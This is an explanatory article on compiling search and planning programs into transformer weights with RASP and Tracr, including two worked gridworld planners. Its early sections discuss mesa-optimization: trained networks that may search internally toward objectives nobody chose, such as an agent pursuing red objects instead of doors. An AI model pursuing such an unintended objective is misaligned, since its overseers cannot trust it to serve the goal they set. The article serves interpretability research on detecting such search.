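# Compiling search and planning algorithms into transformer weights with RASP and Tracr

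## What it means to compile a search procedure into a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. What it computes depends on its weights, a large set of numbers. Engineers usually set these by training, in which a learning algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. The engineers choose how the network learns but not the procedure it ends up with, and it is hard to work out that procedure from the weights.

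To compile a search procedure into a transformer, a programmer first writes it as a short, readable program. A compiler then computes weights that make a transformer carry out the procedure, with no training. *The New Compiler Stack*, a 2026 survey, classifies this work as "neural compilation". Programmers usually write in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The usual compiler is Google DeepMind's Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) used to compile programs that count tokens, sort numbers and check parentheses.

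None of those programs searches. A search procedure considers several options, scores them against an objective and chooses based on the scores, as a route planner or a chess engine does. Compiling one into a transformer would mean computing weights that make the transformer do the same. Ideally, the objective would be in a separate part of the network, so that someone could replace it and the rest would search for something else. Safety researchers suspect that training may produce networks that search using objectives nobody chose. They have few ways to check their methods for detecting this, and a compiled network could provide one.

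### The parts of a transformer

The input to a transformer is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols, each at a numbered position. For every position the network keeps a vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two components. Attention carries information from one position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works at one position at a time and applies the same function at all of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internals of networks, write layer ℓ as

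$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where *h* stands for the residual stream at all positions and the formula omits some rescaling.

In attention, each position computes a score for how well every other position matches what it is set to read, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then receives the weighted average of what those positions hold. For example, a position that puts half its weight on a position holding 4 and half on one holding 8 receives 6. In most language models, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

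Information moves only upward through the layers, so a transformer with twelve layers gets twelve rounds of attention and MLP to produce its next token. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that this puts a hard cap on the number of sequential steps a search algorithm can take, and that because layers do not share weights, a subroutine the algorithm needs five times in a row must exist in five places.

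Trained networks also appear to store more features than the residual stream has dimensions by representing features as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. By default, Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, which makes its networks much easier to interpret.

### Search as the mark of an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms used to discuss the suspicion that trained networks search internally. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A learning algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches over weights. If the network it produces also searches, over actions or plans,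 that network is a mesa-optimizer.

A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that plans routes to red things will do as well in those mazes as one that plans routes to doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses "mesa-optimizer" in this sense and notes that training on next-word prediction could also produce one.

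Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. The person who looked for a good design did the optimizing. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define, and called their definition very mechanistic.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* questions whether internal search is the right thing to look for. It separates two activities that the word "optimization" covers. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output only the best. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. The 2019 definition covers only selection. But a missile may well contain a simple model of its target's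 movements and use a formula to work towards a represented objective, without searching. Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents before they use search. If he is right, a dangerous network could fall outside the definition.

Another doubt is whether training is likely to produce search. Hubinger and colleagues expected it to favour compact solutions such as search algorithms, which store a way of finding good answers instead of an answer for every situation. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that such a program is short to write down but takes a lot of computation to run. Training works within a fixed limit on computation, and a network that uses its few layers to evaluate candidates may perform worse than one that uses them for good rules of thumb. The post makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. It also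 treats search as a matter of degree, so a network that evaluates more candidates is doing more search. John Wentworth uses the term more broadly, for any general method that takes in a problem from a wide class and returns a good plan, whether or not it enumerates anything.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* goes further and predicts that trained transformers will not contain a separate search module. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation and may also calculate a little, so there is no clear answer to whether the grandmaster is "really" searching. This prediction has not been established, and there is some evidence that training can produce tidy programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered simple RASP programs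 from small transformers that had learned algorithmic and formal-language tasks and generalized to longer inputs. But those tasks are very different from planning, and whether larger networks learn such programs remains an open question. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives that worried them.

### Four requirements

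A programmer who writes a planner can stay out of much of this dispute by choosing a case that nearly everybody would count as search. NicholasKees and janus offer two. The route-finding algorithm A* uses an estimate of the remaining distance to a target location, and Monte Carlo tree search, familiar from game-playing programs, uses an evaluation function. In both, the target is a distinct ingredient, and changing it changes how the algorithm narrows down the options. A compiled network belongs with these cases if it meets four requirements:

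1. It represents several options.
2. An identifiable part of it scores them.
3. The choice depends causally on the scores.
4. Someone can replace the scoring part alone, and the unchanged remainder then searches correctly for the new objective.

A simple route finder might store three routes across a town. The bridge takes 7 minutes and has a toll of 3, the market street takes 9 minutes and has a toll of 1, and the ring road takes 12 minutes and is free. The program scores each route by its minutes and picks the lowest score, so it chooses the bridge. If the scores determine the choice, overwriting the bridge's score with 20 while the program runs changes the answer to the market street. If the original score is then restored and the part that reads minutes is replaced with one that reads tolls, the answer should be the ring road, even though the part that picks the lowest score is unchanged.

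The causal requirement is the easiest to neglect, because a network can contain information that does not affect its output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make this point in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which studies language models that seem to plan a word ahead. A model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on plans nothing, yet an observer could probably decode its later outputs from its internal state. They therefore tested for causation by intervening on features in Qwen-3 models, where features representing "accountant" were active before the model had chosen between "a" and "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Their definition of planning requires a represented goal that shapes what comes before it, but not competing candidates with scores, so a model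 could satisfy it and still fail the first two requirements above.

A thermostat does not search either. It measures 17 degrees, compares that with a setting of 20 and turns on the heating. As Demski observes, real thermostats represent their target explicitly. Turning the dial even changes the target and nothing else. But the device never represents "heating on" and "heating off" as alternatives, and it predicts no outcome for either. An explicit, adjustable target is therefore poor evidence of search on its own. A more elaborate device could predict the temperature ten minutes ahead under each action and choose the action that brought it closer to 20. That device would search, though only minimally, and its behaviour might be indistinguishable from that of an ordinary thermostat.

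### Why behaviour cannot settle it

The same holds for any planner with a finite number of possible inputs. If the three travel times in the route finder range from 1 to 20 whole minutes and the objective is still to save time, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible inputs. We could run the planner on all of them, record its answers in a table, and build a second program that only looks up the right row. The two programs would give the same answer to every question, but only the planner would compare routes. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which stores a separate output for each input is never a mesa-optimizer. Letting the user ask for the cheapest route instead of the fastest would not distinguish the programs, since a bigger table can cover both requests. They differ only in mechanism, so telling them apart requires looking inside them.

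*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) quantifies the contrast using addition modulo a prime *p*. A table can change one answer without affecting the others, while a shared rule changes many answers together. For *p* = 5, there are 25 questions with five possible answers each. The table and the shared rule start with identical predictions, but the table's can vary in 100 independent ways and the rule's in 4. However, the same trained network yielded either 100 or 4 depending on which changes were permitted, so the count alone cannot show which mechanism a network uses.

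Lžičař also compiled two RASP programs with Tracr for one small rule, "the previous token is a and the current token is b". One program applied the rule directly and the other broke it into steps. They agreed at all 98 output positions of the 30 possible two-symbol sequences of up to four tokens. Interventions on intermediate steps distinguished the variables the compiler had named from wrongly chosen ones, but at the final output 500 random choices did as well as the correct one. The test also used the compiler to identify which response needed explaining, so it shows that interventions in the right place can tell candidate mechanisms apart when that information is already available.

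### Grading a detector

We usually don't know which algorithm a trained network has learned, so it is hard to interpret the results of a detector, meaning any method intended to find a search procedure or its objective inside a network. NicholasKees and janus discuss a study that trained probes, small classifiers that read a feature from a network's internal state, on the chess program AlphaZero. The probes could predict "king safety", but they might have picked up something correlated with it instead, such as the number of pieces on the board. A miss is also ambiguous, because the network may represent its options in a form the probe cannot read.

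Strong play does not show whether a network searches internally, either. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose network still played very well without its external tree search, with a rating of 3055. The network might simulate moves internally, or its heuristics might be good enough without simulation. If a detector reported search, nobody could tell whether it was right. Any other method used to study the network would need checking too. Barez and colleagues note that circuits, the subsets of a network's components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, may capture only part of the computation and can be difficult to validate. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, add that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and cite work showing that algorithms and circuits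 do not match up one to one.

A compiled network provides the missing answer because its program specifies what it computes and where. Researchers call this ground truth, since the mechanism is known independently of the detector. In their own experiment, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two use counting. They generated 100 variants of each, with the same algorithm but different architectures and weights, and tested whether comparing internal representations could tell the algorithms apart. On their scale, higher values mean the algorithms are harder to distinguish. Pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. Sun and Toneva could interpret this as a success only because they had written all six algorithms.

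To test a search detector in the same way, researchers need a compiled planner and, as a control, a compiled lookup table that gives the same answers without searching. A good detector reports search only in the planner. If it is also meant to locate the objective, researchers can check the location it gives against the program. Collections of networks with known answers already exist for other purposes, including the 84 circuits in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar", because nobody is likely to compile a full language model and Tracr's networks are much simpler than trained ones.

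## How Tracr turns a RASP program into weights

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP to reason about transformers without handling matrices. They could use a RASP program to work out how many layers and attention heads a transformer would need. Attention heads are separate attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. The paper did not cover the weights. Tracr computes them, and its method limits which programs it accepts.

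### RASP's operations

A RASP variable holds one value for each position of the input. Weiss and colleagues call it an s-op, short for "sequence operator". The language starts with two of them: `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from 0. For the input "hello", `tokens` holds h, e, l, l, o and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there. On "hello", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and `tokens == "l"` is true only at the third and fourth positions. These operations correspond to the MLP, and RASP allows almost any elementwise function because a large enough MLP can approximate almost any function.

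Moving information between positions takes two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares two s-ops, called keys and queries, and produces a selector. This is a table of true and false entries with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it might read from. An entry is true if the comparison holds between the column's key and the row's query. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the comparison "less than", the result is

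$$\mathrm{select}([0,1,2],\,[1,2,3],\,<) = \begin{pmatrix} T & F & F \\ T & T & F \\ T & T & T \end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle row has query 2. Keys 0 and 1 are less than 2 and key 2 is not, so the row is true, true, false.

`aggregate` then averages, for each row, the values at the selected positions:

$$\mathrm{aggregate}\left(\begin{pmatrix} T & F & F \\ T & T & F \\ T & T & T \end{pmatrix},\,[10,20,30]\right) = [10,15,20].$$

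The middle position receives 15, the average of 10 and 20. If a row selects a single position, `aggregate` copies the value there, and programs use this to move values between positions. If a row selects nothing, the position receives a default value such as 0.

The last operation, `selector_width`, counts the true entries in each row. For the table above it gives 1, 2, 3. If a selector matches each letter of "hello" with every copy of the same letter, the widths are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, which is how often each letter occurs.

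Each entry of a selector depends only on one key and one query. A planner therefore cannot use a selector to directly pick out the position with the best score, because whether a score is the best depends on all the others. Weiss and colleagues found the same limit with a program for checking two kinds of nested parentheses, whose optimal version needed a "select-best" operation that RASP lacks. A planner can get around this limit by counting, as the sorting program below does.

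There is some evidence that RASP describes real transformers well. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the sizes the programs required. The best network on each task reached between 96% and 100% accuracy. For reversing a sequence, the predicted size was close to the minimum, since removing one of the two layers cut average accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%. For sorting, however, a network with one layer fewer than the program required still averaged 99.0%, apparently because it counted how often each token occurred and worked out the order from the counts, which is feasible with a small alphabet. A RASP program therefore gives a size that is sufficient for a task, but training may find a different algorithm that works in a smaller network.

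### From program to weights

Tracr takes a program written in its Python version of RASP, a list of the tokens that may appear in the input, and a maximum input length. Lindner and colleagues divide the compilation into six steps.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph. Every operation becomes a node, with arrows leading to it from the variables it uses. `tokens` and `indices` are at one end and the output is at the other.
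2. It infers which values each variable can take. The list is always finite because the vocabulary and the input length are.
3. It translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Each block has to come after the ones it depends on, and attention has to alternate with MLPs. Tracr uses the longest path from the input to each node as a guide, then merges blocks that can run in parallel. The arrangement is correct but sometimes deeper than necessary.
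5. It gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, meaning a set of dimensions that no other variable uses. The reservation holds in all layers, even if the program needs the variable in only one.
6. It assembles the weight matrices, combining parallel blocks and splitting each attention head's matrices into the form a standard transformer expects.

The translated blocks are written in Craft, an intermediate language that Lindner and colleagues compare to assembly language. Craft does linear algebra on named dimensions, such as `tokens:x` for "the token here is x" or `indices:2` for "this is position 2". The compiler can then define a matrix by specifying where each named direction should go, without tracking coordinate numbers. The last step, which produces weights for the neural-network library Haiku, is the only one that would have to be rewritten to support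 another library. After compilation, anyone can find where the network stores a variable by looking up its dimensions by name.

Tracr can store a variable as categorical, which is the default, or as numerical. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number itself. A travel time of 1 to 20 whole minutes would take up twenty dimensions if stored as categorical and one if stored as numerical.

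For categorical variables, an MLP block is a lookup table. When a function has two categorical inputs, the block contains one hidden unit for every pair of values, and the unit for the pair (*i*, *j*) computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + y_j - 1),$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the first input has value *i*, *y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the second has value *j*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Only the unit for the actual pair comes out as 1, and its outgoing weights write the answer. For numerical inputs, the block divides the number line into buckets around the values from step 2 and writes a fixed output for each bucket.

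An attention head has to reproduce a table of true and false entries using softmax, the function that turns scores into weights adding up to one. Tracr gives each position a score of 1 if the selector picks it and 0 if not. It also requires an extra beginning-of-sequence token at the front of every input, which normally gets a score of ½. It then multiplies all the scores by 100, so that the weight position *i* puts on position *j* is

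$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{100\,s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{100\,s_{ik}}}.$$

If the selector picks two positions, each gets almost exactly half of the weight, because the extra token's weight is smaller by a factor of *e*<sup>50</sup>. If it picks none, the extra token has the highest score, receives nearly all the weight and supplies the default value.

### A program that counts

The main example in Lindner and colleagues is `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

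```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")                # elementwise: an MLP block
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)   # selector: attention scores
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)         # average: attention output
```

The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, which consists of the token, its position, and a constant 1 that other parts of the network use. One of the token dimensions marks the beginning-of-sequence token. The remaining two dimensions hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs` as plain numbers.

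Suppose the input is x, a, c, x, after the beginning-of-sequence token. The network has two layers, each with attention followed by an MLP. The first layer's attention does nothing, because the architecture has to start with attention even though the program doesn't need to move information between positions yet. The first MLP writes `is_x` using a single connection, which copies the 1 in `tokens:x` to the dimension for `is_x`.

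The attention head in the second layer computes the average. For the position that holds c, the index is 2, so the selector picks the positions with indices 0, 1 and 2. Each gets a third of the attention. Their values of `is_x` are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes ⅓ into the dimension for `frac_prevs`. The second MLP does nothing, and the network reads its output from that dimension.

| Dimension | x | a | c | x |
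|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, after the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

Programs can also use `frac_prevs` as a subroutine. To check parentheses, Lindner and colleagues compute the fractions of opening and closing tokens and subtract one from the other. The compiled model has no more layers than `frac_prevs` alone, because Tracr runs the two calls in parallel and does the subtraction in the second MLP, which `frac_prevs` alone leaves unused. A planner can save layers in the same way by scoring all its options in parallel.

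### A program that sorts

The program `sort_unique` sorts numbers that are all different. It is closer to a planner because it has to compare values with each other. Take the three travel times from the route finder in a jumbled order, 12, 7, 9, at positions 0, 1 and 2:

| Program line | Result |
|---|---|
| `smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)` | 12 selects the 7 and the 9; 7 selects nothing; 9 selects the 7 |
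| `target_pos = selector_width(smaller)` | 2, 0, 1 |
| `sel_sort = select(target_pos, indices, ==)` | position 0 reads the 7; position 1 reads the 9; position 2 reads the 12 |
| `sort = aggregate(sel_sort, tokens)` | 7, 9, 12 |

The ranking happens in the first two lines. Each number's rank is the count of numbers smaller than it, so the smallest gets 0.

A transformer cannot count directly, since attention only produces averages. Tracr gets a count out of an average by letting the beginning-of-sequence token take part on equal terms, with a score of 1 instead of ½. The head then averages a variable that is 1 at that token and 0 everywhere else. If the selector picks *w* positions, the average is

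$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

For the 12, the selector picks two smaller numbers, so *x* is ⅓. The MLP in the same layer then computes the count as *w* = 1/*x* − 1 = 2. Attention in the second layer moves each number to its place, and the second MLP again does nothing.

A planner can reuse the ranking step on its own. If the numbers are scores and lower is better, the best option has rank 0, and attention in the next layer can retrieve it with an ordinary selector. This makes up for the missing select-best operation and adds only one layer regardless of the number of options, because every position computes its rank at the same time.

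One problem in reusing the program is that the paper's listing has "≤" in the first line, while the library of example programs that comes with Tracr, by DeepMind (2022), has "<". With "≤", every number would count itself, so the ranks in the example would be 3, 1, 2. Position 0 would receive nothing, and there would be no position 3 for the 12.

Ties are the other problem. For 7, 7, 9 the ranks are 0, 0 and 2, so position 0 reads from two places and position 1 from none. A planner with two equally good routes would get a mixture of both. The library's `make_sort` avoids this by adding a small multiple of the position to each number before ranking. With whole numbers and a maximum length of three, the keys can become 7, 7⅓ and 9⅔, which gives the ranks 0, 1 and 2 and ranks the earlier option first. This requires a larger vocabulary of keys. Twenty possible travel times at three positions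 make 60 different keys, each with its own dimension.

### What a planner has to work around

Lindner and colleagues could compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, though they had to rewrite some of the programs. Development since then seems to have been mostly maintenance. In *RASP-Synthesis*, a project that contains a copy of Tracr, the commit messages on the compiler files cover Python 3.8 compatibility, dependencies and code formatting, but no new operations. Tracr's own code has two features the paper does not describe: a padding token for inputs shorter than the maximum, and a validator that checks whether Tracr can compile a given program. The restrictions below still limit how a planner can be written.

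**Finite vocabulary and length.** A compiled network works only for the tokens and maximum length that the programmer specified. Raising these limits requires compiling again and makes the network larger. Size grows fastest when one MLP combines several variables. DeepMind's helper for functions of more than two inputs packs the inputs into tuples, and DeepMind warns that these can take up a very large number of dimensions. Three travel times of 1 to 20 minutes produce 8,000 tuples, which is also the number of rows in the lookup table that the planner is supposed to differ from. Putting each route at its own position and using attention to compare the routes in pairs needs only twenty dimensions for the times.

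A selector's keys and queries must be categorical. If a planner computes its scores as plain numbers, it must use an MLP to convert them to categorical form before it can rank them. The conversion uses one dimension for each possible score, so the scores should not take too many different values.

Tracr is stricter than RASP about what a head may average. Numerical values must be 0 or 1, so Tracr cannot compile the earlier average of 10, 20 and 30. A head can only copy categorical values from one position to another. If a program tries to average them, Tracr may compile it without an error and produce a network that gives wrong answers. The validator can catch this only if the programmer supplies an input that triggers the problem.

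Step 2 is meant to list every value a variable can take, but Tracr's code can miss values even for averages of 0s and 1s. For an average over at most three positions, it lists 0, ⅓, ½ and 1 but leaves out ⅔. An MLP that uses the average later has no bucket for ⅔ and may treat it as a neighbouring value. Where a planner needs an exact number, `selector_width` is safer because Tracr lists every possible count.

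**No Boolean combinations of selectors.** In RASP, a programmer can join two selectors with "and" or "or". The original sorting program does this to break ties, selecting a number if it is smaller, or if it is equal and comes earlier. Tracr does not support such combinations in general. Suppose the compiler adds the scores of two selectors. A position that satisfies both gets 2, a position that satisfies one gets 1, and the rest get 0. This works for "and" if the beginning-of-sequence token gets 1½, since only the 2s exceed it. For "or", the 1s and 2s should count equally, but after multiplication by 100 the softmax gives nearly all the attention to the 2s. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other score matrix solves this problem when the variables occupy separate subspaces, except for selectors of a very limited kind.

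The workaround is to combine the variables before selecting. An MLP can first write a single variable whose values are pairs, such as (travel time, position), and one selector can then apply any condition to the pairs. This variable needs one dimension for each possible pair, so twenty times and three positions again require 60 dimensions. If both selectors compare the same two variables, the programmer can instead write one selector with a longer condition.

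Every input must start with a **beginning-of-sequence token**. For a planner, this only adds one token to the input, and the RASP program does not have to mention it. Without the token, a row that selects nothing would behave like a row that selects everything, because softmax weights always sum to one. Lindner and colleagues note that trained transformers sometimes use their first token in a similar way.

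Tracr's networks have no layer normalization, which most language models use to rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. Tracr offers no option to add it. Rescaling a vector would change the value of any variable stored in it as a plain number. The omission does not restrict what a planner can compute, but it is one way a compiled planner differs from the networks researchers want to study.

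By default, positions in a Tracr network can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, unlike in most language models. Tracr can also compile for causal attention, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, but some programs then stop working. `frac_prevs` works in both settings, but `sort_unique` fails with causal attention because a number's rank depends on all the other numbers, including later ones. A planner that uses causal attention can compare all its options only at a position that comes after them.

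RASP has no loop whose length depends on the input, because a transformer's depth is fixed. A Python loop can add the same operations to a program several times, but each repetition becomes another copy in the network, and makes the network deeper if it needs the result of the previous one. A Tracr network can't avoid this within a single pass, although other compilers support loops. Before compiling a planner with Tracr, the programmer therefore has to set a fixed limit on how many steps ahead it searches.

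## Writing a small planner as a RASP program

Two small planners can work within these limits. In both, an agent on a row of numbered cells moves one cell left or right at a time, and the planner must get it to a goal cell. Design A lists every possible plan and picks one that ends at the goal. Design B calculates each cell's distance from the goal, and the agent steps to the neighbouring cell with the smaller distance. Both are worked examples, not published systems. Their traces and layer counts come from hand calculation, not from running compiled networks.

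### Design A: listing every plan

Three moves, each left or right, make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible plans. Design A gives each plan its own input position, numbered 0 to 7. Written as a three-digit binary number, the position gives the plan, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Position 3 is 011, so it represents LRR, and position 6 is 110, so it represents RRL. The user enters the start cell as the token at all eight positions.

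```
end    = tokens + 2*rights(indices) - 3   # cell where the plan ends
score  = 1 if end == 3 else 0             # the goal is cell 3
key    = 8*score + (7 - indices)          # score, then position
better = select(key, key, >)              # plans with a larger key
rank   = selector_width(better)           # how many there are
winner = select(rank, 0, ==)              # the plan with none better
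plan   = aggregate(winner, indices)       # copy out its number
```

The function `rights` counts the 1s in a position's binary number, which is the number of moves to the right. A plan with *r* moves right has 3 − *r* moves left, so it ends at

$$\text{start} + r - (3 - r) = \text{start} + 2r - 3.$$

If the agent starts at cell 2, the program computes these values:

| Position | Plan | End cell | Score | Key | Plans with a larger key |
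|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | LLL | −1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | LLR | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | LRL | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | LRR | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | RLL | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | RLR | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | RRL | 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 7 | RRR | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Position 3 is the only one with no larger key, so every position reads from it and the output is plan 3, LRR.

Three plans reach the goal here, so ranking by score alone would leave a tie and a mixed output, as with the equal travel times earlier. The term 7 − index gives every plan a different key and breaks ties in favour of the earliest plan. It is at most 7, so it cannot outweigh the 8 points for reaching the goal.

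From cell 0, only RRR reaches the goal. The keys are 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 8, so the program selects the last position, which has the largest key. If the programmer changes the goal in the second line from 3 to −1, the answers become LLR from cell 0 and LLL from cell 2. Three plans from cell 0 end at −1, with keys 14, 13 and 11, and LLR has the largest key, 14.

The program scores a plan only by its final cell, so it can choose plans that a user may not expect. With the goal at −1, LLR takes the agent from 0 to −1, past the goal to −2, and back to −1. Stopping early would not improve the score, and a plan has no way to express it anyway. From cell 1, no plan can end at cell 3, because three moves always change an odd cell number to an even one. All eight plans therefore score 0, and the tie-break selects LLL, which takes the agent to −2. A programmer could avoid this by scoring each plan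 as 6 minus its final distance from the goal. From cell 1, the program would then choose LRR, which ends at cell 2. This score has seven possible values instead of two, so the number of possible keys rises from 16 to 56.

### Layers and lookups in design A

Lindner and colleagues provide lookups that take one or two inputs, which is enough for design A. The end cell depends on the token and the position, the score depends only on the end cell, and the key depends on the score and the position. The programmer should write each of these three calculations as a single function, because Tracr may turn a line of ordinary arithmetic into a chain of smaller lookups that takes more layers.

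With one lookup per line, Tracr's rules for assigning operations to layers give a network of five layers:

| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | end cell |
| 2 | idle | score |
| 3 | idle | key |
| 4 | average for counting larger keys | turns the average into a rank |
| 5 | copies the winning plan's number | can turn the number into letters |

The program could run in as few as three layers, since a single large lookup could map the start cell and position directly to the key. The five-layer version is more useful for studying search because it stores the end cell and the score as separate variables. Lindner and colleagues mention that Tracr combines some consecutive elementwise operations, so the programmer should check that both variables still have their own dimensions after compilation. According to DeepMind's documentation for Tracr, a compiled model returns its residual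 stream at every layer, so the programmer can compare each column of the trace with the values in the network.

If the start cell can be 0, 1 or 2, the end-cell lookup has 3 × 8 = 24 entries. There are nine possible end cells, from −3 to 5, so the score lookup has 9. The key lookup has 2 × 8 = 16, and naming the plan takes 8 more. The total is 57 entries, not counting the MLP that turns an average into a rank.

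The sixth line compares ranks with the constant 0. In Tracr, the programmer can do this by writing a condition that uses the rank being read and ignores the position reading it. DeepMind's library counts tokens with a selector of this kind.

### Design B: spreading distances from the goal

Design B gives each cell a position instead of listing plans. It starts with a distance of 0 at the goal and 5 everywhere else. On a row of five cells no real distance exceeds 4, so 5 means "no route found yet". In each round, the program checks whether each cell would have a shorter route to the goal through whichever of its two neighbours has the smaller distance.

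```
dist = 0 if indices == 3 else 5            # the goal is cell 3

three times:
    left  = dist at the cell to the left
    right = dist at the cell to the right
    near  = min(left, right)
    dist  = min(dist, near + 1)

left, right = dist at the two neighbours   # read once more
move   = "L" if left < right else "R"
here   = select(tokens, "S", ==)           # S marks the agent's cell
answer = aggregate(here, move)
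```

The distances develop as follows:

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Round 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In round 1, cell 2 has a 5 on its left and a 0 on its right. The smaller value is 0, so cell 2's distance becomes 1. Cell 1 has only 5s beside it, so it keeps its 5 until round 2, when cell 2 already has a 1. With the goal at cell 1 instead, the final row is 1, 0, 1, 2, 3.

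The distance to the right of cell 0 is then smaller, so an agent there moves right. The network outputs a single move, so the user has to run it again after each step to get the whole route. The program has no "stay" option, so the user should stop running it once the agent arrives at cell 3. Both neighbours of that cell have distance 1, and the program would send the agent right.

This procedure is a simple case of **value iteration**, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states it leads to. In its general form, the update is

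$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V_k(s') \,\big],$$

where *s* is the current state, *a* an action, *r* the immediate reward, *s′* the state that the action leads to, and γ a factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. If actions have uncertain results, the method averages over the possible next states. In design B, every move costs 1, later costs count in full and moves always succeed. Writing the distance *d* for −*V* turns the maximum into a minimum:

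$$d_{k+1}(s) = \min\big(d_k(s),\; 1 + \min_{s'} d_k(s')\big).$$

Keeping the old distance as a candidate holds the goal at 0. Otherwise the goal cell would change to 2 in round 2, because its neighbours would be at distance 1.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) includes related RASP programs for graphs in which several arms lead away from a central node. The model has to find the arm that leads to a given target. One program passes the target back along its arm to the arm's first node. Like design B, this carries information from the goal to the place where the choice happens. It needs no distances, since an arm contains only one route. Another program carries the final node of every arm to the arm's beginning. That is closer to design A, because the outcome of every option can then be compared with the target.

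### Making the rounds work in Tracr

The two ends of the row can break design B. The `shift_by` function in DeepMind's library reads from a neighbouring position, but it returns an empty value when there is no neighbour. In a compiled network, an empty categorical value is a vector of zeros, and a two-input lookup that receives one also writes zeros. Cells 0 and 4 would therefore lose their distances in round 1. Cells 1 and 3 would read from them and lose theirs in round 2, and cell 2 would follow in round 3, leaving the whole row blank.

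The solution is to have a cell at the end of the row read from itself when it has no neighbour:

```
left  = aggregate(select(indices, indices, k == max(q - 1, 0)), dist)
right = aggregate(select(indices, indices, k == min(q + 1, 4)), dist)
```

Here *q* is the position that reads and *k* is the position it reads from. Each selector picks exactly one cell. If a cell reads its own distance, the result doesn't change, because adding one never makes the distance shorter.

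Each update compares three numbers, the cell's own distance and those of its two neighbours, but a Tracr lookup accepts at most two inputs. The program therefore takes the minimum of two of the numbers, then the minimum of that result and the third. With six possible distances, this takes two lookups of at most 36 entries each. Packing the three numbers into a tuple would take three lookups, two to build the tuple and one to compute the minimum, and would require a variable with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 dimensions.

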